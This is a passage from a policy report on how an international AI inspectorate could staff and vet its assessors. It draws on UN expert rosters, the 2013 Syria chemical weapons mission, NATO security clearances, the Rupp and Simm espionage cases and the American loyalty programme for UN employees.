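Training varies a good deal among the experts on the roster. The most recent basic course, the seventh since 2022, was held in Johannesburg in July 2026 for 16 experts from 11 countries. Over two weeks they practised taking samples, recording who had handled each one, and interviewing witnesses. If the other courses were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken one since 2022, or about one in six of those on the roster, although some of the rest trained earlier. The January 2026 issue of UNODA's *The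 Secretary-General's Mechanism* describes the first refresher course, held in October 2025 mainly for people who had trained more than five years before. UNODA also contacts everyone on the roster once a year to check who responds and who is available. Donors such as Canada and Britain pay for most of the courses, and UNODA warned in the same issue that funding for 2026 was less certain.

The Secretary-General is expected to decide within 24 hours of receiving a complaint whether to investigate and, if possible, to send a team within another 48. He appoints the experts but notifies them in whatever way he has agreed with their governments, so a government may well know that its expert has been chosen before the expert travels. Governments are also expected to equip their experts as far as they can. This poses little risk when a ministry supplies a gas mask, but a laptop it supplies could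 copy files from the servers under inspection. The AI inspectorate should therefore supply all the equipment itself.

Under the 1989 procedure, experts must not reveal what they have learned until the UN publishes the final report, unless the Secretary-General gives permission. The procedure sets no rule for after publication. This may be reasonable for soil samples, but B's training methods and the attack programs would still need protecting afterwards. Rostered assessors would need a duty of secrecy that outlasts the case, like the one that binds former IAEA staff.

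The final report has to name the team and give its joint conclusions, and any expert who disagrees can add her own view. This helps prevent biased findings, because the majority can't hide a dissent. But the expert's government can see which side she took, and she may be working for it again by then.

### The Syria mission of 2013

The Mechanism's only investigation since 1992 was in Syria. The Syrian government asked for it on 20 March 2013, the day after a suspected chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up the mission the next day and soon appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish professor, to lead it.

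Ban filled the rest of the team without using the roster. He asked the OPCW to provide experts and the World Health Organization (WHO) to help with the medical work, according to the mission's final report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). Of the 19 members it names, 13 belonged to the OPCW's part of the mission and five to the WHO's. The best-known case is therefore a weak test of the roster, but it shows that permanent organisations can put together a team quickly, since the members met in The Hague on 2 April, 13 days after Syria's request.

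Russia's deputy foreign minister called for the mission to include experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, "including Russian and Chinese chemists", TASS reported. The UN refused. According to Inner City Press (2013), a UN reporter's blog, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, confirmed the refusal and said the UN's reason was that nobody should come from a permanent member. Churkin asked why, in that case, the UN had not also excluded people from NATO countries. The mission's final report doesn't mention the exclusion or give any team member's nationality except Sellström's. It names the countries of the five laboratories that tested the samples. None was a permanent member, but two, Germany and the Netherlands, belonged to NATO.

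The team did not reach Damascus until 18 August, 151 days after Syria had asked for it. The main obstacle was disagreement over which attacks it could investigate, so a better roster would not have helped. Syria would accept an investigation only at Khan al-Asal, but France and Britain had reported other attacks, including one in Homs, and the UN wanted access there too, according to the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 30 April 2013* (2013). Syria's ambassador blamed "some influential countries" for the delay, as Besheer (2013) reported in *Syria Denies Delaying Chemical Weapons Probe*.

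Three days after the team arrived, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The inspectors reached Ghouta within a week because they were already in the city, and the UN published their report on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. They would have met the AI inspectorate's deadline, but only because the months of negotiation were already over.

Excluding the permanent members did not produce agreement about the attack. Britain, France and the United States said the report confirmed the Syrian government's guilt, while Russia blamed the rebels. In remarks quoted by The Moscow Times (2013), Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the investigation incomplete without evidence from other sources, but did not object to the inspectors' nationalities. The UN answered that inspectors had meticulously documented who handled every sample, according to another report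 in The Moscow Times (2013). Sellström also avoided the worst of the argument because his instructions were to determine only whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them.

How the inspectors handled evidence from governments probably did more for their credibility than their nationalities did. Russia gave them a report of sarin at Khan al-Asal, and France gave them one of sarin at Saraqueb. The inspectors studied both reports but relied on neither, because they could not verify who had handled the samples. The AI inspectorate should treat A's attack programs with the same caution.

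### Inspectors who train for a treaty that is not in force

Churkin's complaint was easy to make because the 1989 procedure has no rule on which nationalities to exclude. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bars nationals of both the state requesting an inspection and the state under suspicion from the team. States nominate most of the inspectors. Up to 40 inspectors can be at a site, and they must arrive within six days of the request.

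The treaty has not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so nobody has carried out a real inspection. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless trains "surrogate inspectors", who keep their jobs in national laboratories and ministries and meet for courses and exercises. In 2014 they spent five weeks in Jordan rehearsing an inspection.

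This is closer to what an AI inspectorate needs than most of the UN's courses are, because the inspectors practise the whole job with the people they may later work beside. A rostered biologist who had never met the inspectorate's engineers could spend the first week of a 30-day case learning how they work. The AI inspectorate could test the roster every year with a mock complaint. But this would test only competence, because even a very realistic exercise gives an agent placed on the roster no reason to misbehave.

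### The EU and UN panels on AI

The EU's scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI models. Experts apply to the Commission themselves, so a government can't decide whom to offer. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires them to be independent of any company that provides AI systems, to publish a declaration of interests and to take no instructions from anyone.

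Members of the EU panel may see confidential evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code. Members must keep what they learn confidential. But the Act's confidentiality rules were written for trade secrets, and the Act does not require members to hold a security clearance, so a place on the panel would not qualify anyone to read the reports of A's informant.

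Someone with company ties can more easily join the UN's scientific panel on AI. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the panel, candidates are found through an open call. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two of the same nationality or from the same institution. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is probably enough for them, because their remit excludes military AI and gives them no right to see confidential evidence, but it would be too weak for people who read a competitor's training methods.

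The AI inspectorate could invite members of either panel to join its roster. The EU's rules would already have removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but State A might still object if its companies were in dispute with the Commission.

### What can go wrong with a roster

A government can nominate the people it trusts most and leave out those who might embarrass it, and the UN can pick only from the resulting roster. Technical qualifications are also a poor guide to conduct. One of the six experts who wrote the 1989 procedure was Anatoly Kuntsevich, a Soviet general and chemical weapons specialist. Six years later the United States imposed sanctions on him for helping Syria's chemical weapons programme.

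Rostered experts go back to their regular employers after a case. When an expert returns to her ministry, her boss can simply ask what she saw, whereas a permanent assessor who wants to tell her government about B's model has to arrange secret meetings. An engineer may return to a company that competes with the one he has just examined.

Vetting also goes out of date between cases. UNODA's yearly call shows whether an expert is still available, but not whether she has acquired debts, a new employer or a friend in an intelligence service. This matters more in AI than in most fields because people change jobs so often. A researcher with no company ties in January may be working for a developer by June.

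Finally, there may not be many independent experts to nominate. Most leading researchers work for American or Chinese companies, and those at universities often depend on developers for grants, free computing or consultancy fees. An inspectorate that excluded everyone with such ties might be left with people who had never tested an advanced model. It could instead bar experts only from cases involving a company they have ties to or one of its close competitors, but there are so few leading developers that nearly all of them compete closely with each other.

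### Longer lists, lotteries and repeated checks

The inspectorate could ask states to nominate far more experts than it needs. Suppose a case about a biological model requires four rostered biologists, and each has an even chance of being free. The inspectorate needs 13 on its list to be 95 per cent sure of getting four, although eight would be enough on average. If half of the world's suitable biologists are nationals of A or B, who can't take part in a case between the two, it needs 26. Providing the same cover in four specialties would take 104 people, four times the number of permanent staff who would get the strictest vetting. No more people would read each file, but the inspectorate would have to vet many people who might never see one.

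Choosing the four by lot would stop a government from getting its favourite assigned to a particular case, but it would not keep out a placed agent. If one of the 13 eligible biologists is an agent and all 13 are available, the agent has a 31 per cent chance of being chosen. If three of the 13 are agents nominated by one state, the chance that at least one is chosen is 71 per cent. The inspectorate should therefore limit how many names each state can offer in each specialty, although this would exclude some good people from the few countries that have many.

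An agent would also make sure to be available. If the other 12 each have an even chance of being available, a single agent's chance of a place rises to about 60 per cent. The inspectorate could reduce this advantage by drawing lots months ahead and paying those chosen to stay available for a set period. Employers would dislike this, and some experts would leave the list. A lottery may also select four beginners, so at least one place should go to somebody who has worked on a case or a full exercise.

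Repeated checks would catch some of the changes that a single investigation misses. Experts could declare their employer, funding and shareholdings every six months and again on the day they are called, and undergo a full investigation every three years. For 104 people, that is about 35 full investigations a year. Persuading experts to accept these checks may be the harder problem. A professor who expects one case in a decade has little reason to let an investigator question her former husband every three years, and the experts who value their privacy most may also be the most independent of their governments.

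Letting experts apply directly, as the EU does, would take the choice away from governments. However, a government that did not nominate an expert may be slow to clear her or may refuse to.

None of these measures would stop an expert from taking knowledge back to an employer. The inspectorate could pay people to stay away from AI companies for a year after a case, but the salaries of senior AI engineers would make this very expensive. Giving rostered experts a narrow task would be cheaper. Four biologists could judge whether a model's instructions would work, and they would not need to know which company built the model or how. They would still take home whatever the instructions had taught them, so the narrow task would protect the company better than the public.

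## Relying on national clearances that other states accept

Permanent staff and rostered experts would both need vetting. The AI inspectorate could leave most of that work to governments by asking each assessor to hold a security clearance from their own country. NATO, a military alliance, has relied on its members' clearances for decades. Each of its 32 member states investigates its own nationals, and the others accept the result.

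### How an official gets access to NATO's secrets

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) binds all members. A manager at a NATO body first decides what grade of information a post involves. The grades run from Restricted, which requires no clearance, through Confidential and Secret to Cosmic Top Secret. The national security authority of the official's home state, or another office the state has chosen, then investigates the official and decides whether to grant a clearance. If it grants one, it sends the NATO body a certificate. The body explains the security rules to the official, who acknowledges them in writing, and shows her only the information her job requires.

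For Confidential and Secret clearances, investigators must cover at least the last five years. They confirm the official's identity and nationality, have her fill in a questionnaire, and search police and security records. For Cosmic Top Secret, they must also look into her finances, education, jobs and military service, and interview people who know her. These enquiries go back at least ten years, or seven if the investigators carry out the interviews.

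Every member applies the same 14 criteria. They include whether the official has spied, associated with spies or terrorists, or lied to the investigators, and whether she drinks heavily, uses drugs or has a criminal record. They also cover serious debts, "unexplained affluence", and whether somebody could blackmail her or put pressure on her relatives. Each state applies the criteria under its own laws, and it may still clear someone with debts if it has no doubts about her loyalty. Two states could therefore assess the same person and reach opposite decisions.

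Other members learn little from the certificate. It gives the official's name, date and place of birth, nationality, the government that cleared her, the highest grade she may see and an expiry date. It has a space for remarks but no field for what the investigators found. The other members recognise the home state's decision that she can be trusted up to a certain grade without seeing the file, and the directive gives them no way to reopen the case.

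A clearance lasts for up to ten years, or seven for Cosmic Top Secret. When it is due for renewal, the NATO body sends the home state a new questionnaire and the official's security record. If the home state asks, the country where the official works and any other member state where she has lived will search their records. The home state then sends the NATO body only its decision.

The home state also decides whether to withdraw a clearance. If colleagues at NATO become suspicious of an official, the body that employs her must report their suspicions to her home state, which may leave the clearance in place. If the state withdraws the clearance, it must immediately tell the employer, which must then cut off her access. NATO bodies control access to their own papers, so they can presumably keep her away from some of them while the state decides.

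A person from a non-NATO country who serves in a NATO member's armed forces or ministries may also have access to NATO secrets for a particular operation or programme. The member must be willing to share its own secrets of that kind with the person's country, must have vetted the person as strictly as a NATO national, and must have enough legal power over the person to punish a leak. Nuclear information and other special categories remain off limits.

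NATO's rules are looser for interpreters. If nobody else can do the job, an interpreter without a suitable clearance, even one from outside NATO, may see specific documents up to Cosmic Top Secret. An AI inspectorate with too few biologists would face similar pressure to make exceptions for the ones it could find.

### What a home state needs from the employer

Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), Britain will consider vetting a British employee of an international organisation only if it already has a security agreement or similar understanding with that organisation. The AI inspectorate would therefore need an agreement with Britain, and probably with most other members, before it could ask for any certificates.

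Britain's Security Check, which covers material up to Secret, takes about a month on average, and Developed Vetting, for Top Secret, typically takes three to six months. Applicants have 30 days to fill in the online form, which is as long as the AI inspectorate has for an entire case. Britain also refuses "speculative vetting requests", and it might well treat a request to vet a rostered biologist as one, since she may never be called up.

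British officials cannot easily watch someone who works for an organisation abroad. The UK government warns that a clearance reflects what officials knew at the time of vetting, and that they rely on the employer to report later concerns. But the employer has never seen the vetting file and may not know what to look for. For example, a manager who notices that an assessor has started to gamble would be more worried if she knew he hid gambling debts ten years ago.

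### How far the EU differs

The EU also leaves the checks to home states. The EU Council's 2013 security rules have similar grades, nearly the same criteria and the same minimum periods of five and ten years.

The EU's rules differ fairly little from NATO's. Home states must review a Top Secret clearance at least every five years, compared with seven at NATO. The EU also separates the home state's verdict more clearly from permission to see documents. When the home state reports that it knows nothing against an official, the EU institution decides for itself whether to authorise access. The institution can therefore refuse, but it does not see the file either, so it will seldom have grounds to. The extra decision also did not stop Hungary's intelligence service from learning, through the screening requests, which Hungarians handled sensitive papers.

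### Depending on the weakest investigator

Since a certificate from any member gives the same access, an intelligence service can look for the member whose checks are easiest to pass. Suppose that 21 of the AI inspectorate's 22 members each catch nine out of ten agents, and the other member catches only half. If agents applied through member states at random, about 12 per cent would get through. If they all applied through the weak state, half would, even if the other 21 states improved their checks to catch 19 out of 20. In practice, the service's choice would be somewhat limited, because it would need a citizen of the weak state or a convincing false identity like Cherkasov's.

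NATO's larger members accept the certificates of all the other members, but limit the danger by keeping their best secrets for a few trusted allies. The United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filter the intelligence they give the alliance, according to *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009). State A could not withhold reports in the power-grid case, because the inspectorate would give no weight to any it had not seen.

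### Rainer Rupp: an honest state deceived

Rainer Rupp, a West German, joined the economics unit at NATO headquarters in Brussels in 1977 with a West German clearance. He had already worked for the Stasi, East Germany's intelligence and security service, for eight years. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994) reports that a Stasi recruiter approached him in 1967, when he was a 22-year-old student activist. Rupp was 50 pfennigs short for a bowl of goulash, and the recruiter, who was at the next table, paid the difference and struck up a conversation.

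Prosecutors said that Rupp checked out 1,737 documents between 1977 and 1989. He photographed them at home and often left the film in beer cans for collection. Some of the documents were classified Cosmic Top Secret, and they included plans for using nuclear weapons in a war. The Stasi passed the material on to the KGB. The judge said the material would have been "decisive" if war had broken out, and sentenced Rupp to 12 years in prison. His British wife, who had helped him until 1980, received a suspended sentence.

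The damage is hard to assess because war did not break out. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* discusses Stasi files showing that East German agents, whom it does not name, had given Moscow enough information to know that NATO's strategy was defensive. Soviet leaders still suspected that the strategy concealed a surprise attack.

West Germany had strong reason to keep Rupp out, since its own territory would have been the battlefield. It was also wealthy and had long experience of East German spies. People knew about his student politics but put them down to youthful enthusiasm, he told The Berliner in *The spy who saved the world*. That was probably a sensible view of most student activists in 1967.

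His certificate was issued in good faith but was wrong for as long as he worked at NATO, and NATO's current minimum standards might not have caught him either. An investigation covering the previous five or seven years would not have gone back as far as his recruitment, and a ten-year one would only just have reached it. In any case, the proof was in Stasi files, and Germany identified him only in 1993, after the East German state had collapsed.

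### Herman Simm: a spy in charge of the certificates

Estonia joined NATO in March 2004, and Herman Simm headed the country's national security authority from June 2004 to November 2006. He had been spying for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, since 1995. Simm issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to see NATO and EU secrets. His duties also included signing agreements with partner countries to protect classified information, according to The Baltic Times' *Simm gets 12 years for treason*.

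Simm had served in the Soviet police and had been a KGB informant. According to the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008*, investigators had only ten days to check him when the Defence Ministry hired him in August 1995, and they found no reason to object. Estonia, unlike Latvia and Lithuania, had no surviving lists of local KGB personnel to search. The Security Police say the SVR had not yet recruited him at the time of the check. That is possible, but the SVR must have recruited him soon afterwards, because the Security Police also date his spying from that summer. NATO's investigators thought he might never have stopped working for Moscow.

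The failure of later checks is harder to excuse. Estonia's interior minister said in a broadcast that Simm had passed "very serious checks" as late as the first half of 2007, when he had been a spy for nearly 12 years, Withers reports in *Simm had security clearance in 2007* (2008). The minister added that NATO partners had checked him too, and that nothing in his finances had raised concern. Yet Lobjakas reports that Simm owned about half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and took frequent holidays. NATO's current criteria include unexplained wealth for this reason.

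Police arrested him in September 2008, and in February 2009 a court sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. Associated Press (2019) reported that a court later granted him parole and that two Russian diplomats had lost their accreditation to NATO because of the case.

Schmid and Ulrich (2010), in *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, describe a classified 141-page NATO report that called Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history and said he had compromised encryption systems and intelligence analyses. After a counterespionage conference in 2006, he gave Russia a disc with the names of all known and suspected Russian spies in NATO. But the head of the Estonian Security Police said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe" and that the country would not have to rebuild any system from scratch. He had an interest in reassuring Estonia's allies, while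 NATO's investigators were writing in secret and had less reason to play the case down.

The Estonian Security Police published a count of the documents Simm collected. At least 24 contained Estonian state secrets, and at least 362, about 15 times as many, contained secrets that other countries and organisations had shared with Estonia. At least 2,908 more were internal documents, which may be why some reports mention thousands and others a few hundred. A small country that joins a system of mutual recognition receives far more secrets than it contributes, so most of the harm from a bad clearance falls on its allies.

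Simm could also help Russia find its next recruits. As a security official, he asked up to 60 questions about each candidate, including whether they had a weakness for cars, women or alcohol, according to Schmid and Ulrich. The Security Police found that he had collected personal data that could help a foreign service recruit other Estonians. The KGB had wanted the UN's personnel files for the same reason.

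Before Estonia joined NATO, experts checked how it protected state secrets and concluded that it met NATO's requirements. At that time Simm ran the Defence Ministry department responsible for protecting those secrets. Inspectors can examine safes, procedures and training records, but they cannot tell from these whether the person in charge is loyal. An AI inspectorate that relied on national certificates would need to trust 22 people in that position.

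### Could the United States and China accept each other's certificates?

Rupp deceived West Germany and Simm deceived Estonia, and each state prosecuted the man it had vouched for once it found out. But if the rivals accepted each other's clearances, they would have the problem that the UN had with its Soviet staff, because the state that issued the clearance might itself have placed the agent.

| What makes recognition work | Inside NATO | Between the United States and China |
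|---|---|---|
| A shared enemy | Members mostly fear the same intelligence services | Each fears the other's |
| Common standards | One set of criteria and minimum checks | None, though they could negotiate one |
| Inspection of security offices | Experts examine each member's system | Neither would be likely to admit the other's experts |
| An interest in honest certificates | A spy would betray the home state's secrets too | A spy could bring home the other side's secrets |
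| Punishment | The home state prosecutes | The home state may be the one that benefits |

Common standards would be the easiest of these to provide but would achieve little by themselves. NATO's criteria count contact with a hostile intelligence service against an official, unless the contact was "authorised in the course of official duty". The exception is reasonable for allies, whose officials sometimes have to meet foreign intelligence officers. If the United States and China adopted the same wording, each could clear its own intelligence officers without breaking the rules.

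An honest investigation by a rival would not help much either, because its investigators would be looking for people who might betray the rival, not people who work for it. Suppose that 100 candidates from state A include ten who work for A's intelligence service and four others who might sell secrets to somebody else. If A's investigators catch two of the four and leave the ten alone, 98 candidates remain, and the share who work for A rises slightly, from 10 to 10.2 per cent. A's certificate is therefore worthless to state B, which is mainly worried about those ten.

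NATO's rule on foreigners would also exclude a Chinese assessor from American evidence, or an American from Chinese evidence. It requires the country giving access to be willing to share the same kind of national secrets with the person's country, and to have enough legal power to punish the person. The United States and China do not trust each other with such secrets, and neither could punish an assessor who leaked its evidence and then went home.

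Penalties might make states more honest in their certificates. The inspectorate could suspend all of a state's assessors for five years if one of them turned out to be a placed agent. But if the inspectorate caught only one agent in five, four would succeed for each one caught, so the suspension would have to harm the state more than four times as much as a successful agent would benefit it. That would be very hard to achieve if the agent could obtain the weights of an advanced model. The state would also deny placing the agent, and the inspectorate would lose many of its best experts just when it needed them. The penalty might even encourage a rival to fabricate evidence against an honest assessor.

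### Narrower uses

Although A and B are rivals, neither wants criminals to get hold of programs that can disable a power grid, so each has a reason to warn the inspectorate about a candidate who drinks heavily or has sold secrets before. A home-state certificate could therefore offer some protection against carelessness and theft for private gain, but not against spying for the home state. It would be more useful for vetting assessors who examine attack programs than for vetting those who read the informant's reports.

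The inspectorate could also accept certificates within each bloc. Suppose ten of its members are allies of A and already recognise one another's clearances, four have a similar arrangement with B, and eight belong to neither group. A could let two intelligence specialists from its allies read the informant's reports within days. The specialists could tell the inspectorate which buildings to visit and which chip records to request, and a mixed team could then test the model. B would not have to believe the reports, because the finding would depend on the test.

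This would work only for choosing where to look. If B refused the test and the reports became the main evidence, B would dismiss the judgement of two people whom A's allies had cleared, and several of the eight unaligned members might agree with B. The arrangement would also favour the United States in practice, because it has many allies with established vetting systems, whereas China has no alliance comparable to NATO to supply cleared experts.

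For the other assessors, the inspectorate could ask home states for facts instead of verdicts. It can't check whether someone is loyal, but it can check whether he was born in Lyon, worked at a particular laboratory from 2019 to 2023 and has a criminal record. A state that lied about such facts would be more likely to be caught than one that vouched for a bad character. Someone at the inspectorate would still have to check the facts against other evidence, and many governments would refuse to let it see the police files behind their answers.

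## Vetting by the international body itself

If home states supplied facts instead of verdicts, the AI inspectorate would need its own investigators to check them. The investigators could do a lot without any government's help if the applicant co-operated. Suppose a 38-year-old engineer applies to be an attack specialist. She comes from one of the twenty members other than A and B, took her doctorate in A and then worked for three years at a company in B.

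### What investigators could find out

| Part of the file | What they can check themselves | What they can get if she agrees | What only a state knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether old classmates recognise her | Birth and family records | Whether it issued a real passport in a false name |
| Education | Her published thesis | University records | Whether an intelligence service paid her fees |
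| Work | Papers, public code, former colleagues | Contracts and payslips | Any secret government work |
| Money | Public registers of property and companies | Tax returns, bank statements, credit reports | Banks' reports of suspicious payments |
| Foreign contacts | Co-authors, conferences, public posts online | Old passports, a list of relatives abroad | Border records and phone taps |
| Criminal record | Press reports and published judgments | A police certificate | Investigations that never reached court |
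| Intelligence files | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

Investigators can get many records with a candidate's consent, because people can usually get copies of their own. Investigators should ask the bank or university to send the records directly, since the candidate could forge a document that she handed over herself. They would still see only the bank accounts she told them about.

They would also need B's permission to interview her former colleagues there. The inspectorate's founding treaty could require every member to allow such interviews, but a colleague who expected the police to ask what he had said might say little.

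The last row of the table matters most for catching an agent placed by her home state, because her degree, jobs and bank account may all be genuine. Her home state would not admit to placing her, but another state's intelligence service might know. The inspectorate could therefore send her name to all 22 members and ask for warnings.

Such enquiries can harm an innocent person. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024) describes a stateless Palestinian UN employee whom UN investigators suspected of trying to buy a forged passport. The investigators wrote to dozens of countries about him, and border officers in several of them then repeatedly detained and questioned him when he travelled on UN business. In 2013 a UN tribunal awarded him compensation. The AI inspectorate should send the names of all its candidates together, in the same form, so that no enquiry suggests suspicion of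 a particular person.

The inspectorate could manage the vetting for 60 posts. Suppose it investigates two candidates for each post, and a full investigation takes 20 working days and a lighter one takes four. With 26 posts in the strictest grade and 34 in the lighter one, the investigations would take 1,312 working days, or about a year's work for six investigators. Those investigators would know every assessor's weaknesses, so the inspectorate would have to vet them at least as carefully as the assessors.

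### What the UN's rules allow

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments. It also commits each member state to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence the staff. An AI inspectorate would probably adopt similar rules.

The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service*, revised in 2025, apply the same ban on instructions to officials on secondment from a government as to all other staff. Under the standards, governments should not lobby for particular candidates or put undue pressure on staff who are looking for a government job. An organisation may also require some staff to disclose assets and relationships, if it keeps the answers confidential and uses them only for defined purposes. That would give the inspectorate a basis for asking the engineer about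 her money and contacts, but no power to make a bank or a government confirm her answers.

Tavadian argues that international staff owe their duties to the organisation and not directly to its member states, so the organisation acts as a buffer between staff and states. He adds that people who get a post with their government's help may feel indebted to that government. A home state that can grant or refuse a clearance could easily create that feeling.

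Article 100 does not expressly forbid governments from telling an organisation what they know about a candidate. The United States did this systematically for more than 30 years.

### The American loyalty programme

In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communism, and Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed some who refused to answer. A commission of jurists advised him not to employ any American if he had reasonable grounds to think that person was likely to engage in espionage or subversion against the United States. The State Department's *Circular airgram*, a message to American diplomats in February 1953, welcomed the advice as the first "impartial and responsible pronouncement" that he could and should remove such people.

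President Truman had created a loyalty programme for Americans at the UN the month before. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) gives the procedure as later presidents amended it:

1. The Secretary-General sends the US government the name of every American whom the UN employs or is considering.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI, the government's personnel office and, where appropriate, military intelligence.
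3. If they find anything "derogatory", the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A Loyalty Board of at least three US officials offers the person a hearing and decides whether there is a "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty to the US government.
5. The State Department sends the board's opinion to the Secretary-General.

The opinion was advisory, and the order acknowledged that the Secretary-General alone was responsible for choosing staff. But in practice the UN would not put Americans on its payroll until the investigation was over. The programme covered more than 3,000 Americans in its early years. Officials told Congress that by 1963 only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds, but that organisations had "in many instances" decided not to select someone for that reason. Counting dismissals would therefore miss most of the programme's effect, and candidates whom an organisation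 passed over might never learn why.

The people Lie had dismissed went to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, and eleven of them won awards totalling $179,420. Some member states argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay. The International Court of Justice's *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) rejected this by nine votes to three. The Assembly had set up the Tribunal as an independent court whose judgments were final, so the UN already owed the money.

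The Assembly could still change the rules for later cases, and had recently allowed the Secretary-General to pay compensation, normally no more than two years' salary, instead of reinstating staff. A similar rule would suit the AI inspectorate, because an independent tribunal could decide whether the inspectorate had treated an assessor fairly without forcing the director to give the informant's reports to someone he no longer trusted.

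### Peter Duberg and the meaning of integrity

The American programme also covered UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency in Paris. Peter Duberg, an American who had worked there since 1949, ignored questionnaires from his government in 1953 and 1954. He then refused, on grounds of conscience, to appear before the Loyalty Board at the American embassy.

UNESCO's Director-General, himself an American, had just promised to renew the contracts of all professional staff who were needed and met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. He told Duberg that refusing to appear before the board was inconsistent with the integrity UNESCO required, and let his contract expire at the end of 1954. Nobody had questioned Duberg's competence, according to the International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956).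 UNESCO's own appeals board sided with him, but the Director-General overruled it.

The tribunal that hears UNESCO's staff disputes then ruled in favour of Duberg and three colleagues in the same position. UNESCO argued that the tribunal had no power to hear the cases, but the International Court of Justice held that it did.

In its judgment on one of those colleagues, David Leff, which Tavadian quotes, the tribunal pointed out that UNESCO had 72 member states. If UNESCO helped one of them test its citizens' loyalty, it would have to help the other 71. Staff would then have no security in matters of conscience, which would make it harder for them to do their jobs.

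The AI inspectorate would have 22 such states, including both rivals. Suppose an assessor from B concludes that a company in B broke the agreement, and B's embassy summons her to a loyalty hearing. She can't explain herself without revealing confidential evidence. If the inspectorate treated her silence as a lack of integrity, B could get rid of her by asking questions she can't answer.

### How American courts ended the programme

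*Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, concerned a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization (WHO). The FBI had investigated him in 1970 for a six-month job there, and he did not want to be investigated again. The executive order requiring these investigations allowed officials to consider "advocacy" of revolution or sedition. The court ruled the order unlawful for WHO applicants because it would lead people who hoped for a job there to avoid legal political speech. WHO apparently had no such vetting arrangement with any other country.

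A loyalty check can backfire, as it did with William Hinton, a farmer who wrote books about China. He advised a UN grassland project in Inner Mongolia from 1980 to 1982 and passed the check each year. In 1983 his clearance was delayed for about 20 months. The UN agency did not hire him that year, so he returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government.

Hinton blamed his political writing for the delay, but the government disputed this. In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order. The order did not define "derogatory information" or require anyone to check its accuracy, and it let officials pass such information to an employer before the applicant could reply.

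The government had also argued that an international organisation might put someone like Hinton on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that he represented American interests. On that reasoning, the loyalty check would have selected national representatives, but under Article 100 international staff do not represent their countries. With a similar check, an AI inspectorate seeking an American with good technical judgement could end up with someone Washington had approved for her politics.

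*U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that the court also barred the US government from advising any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen. The government asked to drop its appeal.

A narrower programme might survive in court. The judge in Hinton's case objected that the order covered every employee, whatever their duties. Checking only the 26 assessors in the strictest grade, against a clear list of relevant conduct, would be easier to defend. But the checks would still test loyalty to the United States, which would not reassure China.

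### Judging contacts instead of nationality

The inspectorate could vet people on their ties to a government or company instead of their nationality. The United States already does this in part of its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military technology. Under Section 126.18, nationality alone does not prevent a company's employee from seeing controlled material. The company can rely on a clearance from the government of the country where it operates, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

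The 2026 Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that American AI companies should use similar checks on foreign researchers. Most staff would need only basic screening. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move the models' weights would face the most thorough investigation.

The export order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was crude by comparison. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the government lifted the order 18 days later.

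The wording of ITAR would cause problems in an AI inspectorate, because AI researchers routinely work with foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. Someone with five co-authors picked at random from all these researchers would have a 91 per cent chance of having at least one who took their first degree there. A rule against continuing contact with Chinese nationals would exclude nearly everyone qualified, as would an equivalent rule about Americans.

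The inspectorate should therefore ask which contacts give a government or company a hold over the applicant. A grant from country B's defence ministry, shares in the company under inspection or the promise of a job there would all do so, but occasional joint papers with people in B would not. An applicant whose mother lives in B has done nothing wrong, but B could threaten the mother. The inspectorate could hire that applicant and assign them only to cases that don't involve B.

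Membership in a political party is harder to judge. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, who swear to carry out its decisions and guard its secrets. Taken literally, this oath conflicts with a promise to take no instructions from governments. But if the inspectorate rejected every member, it would lose many of China's best engineers, and China might well leave. The inspectorate could instead ask members to give up party duties while in post, but it would struggle to check that they had.

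Contact rules work best on people who answer honestly. An honest applicant might list 40 harmless contacts, while a planted agent would leave the important one off the form. Nationality would still matter for the most sensitive work. Just Security accepts that American companies may have to keep Chinese nationals away from some weapons-related tests, because the policy under ITAR is to refuse them licences.

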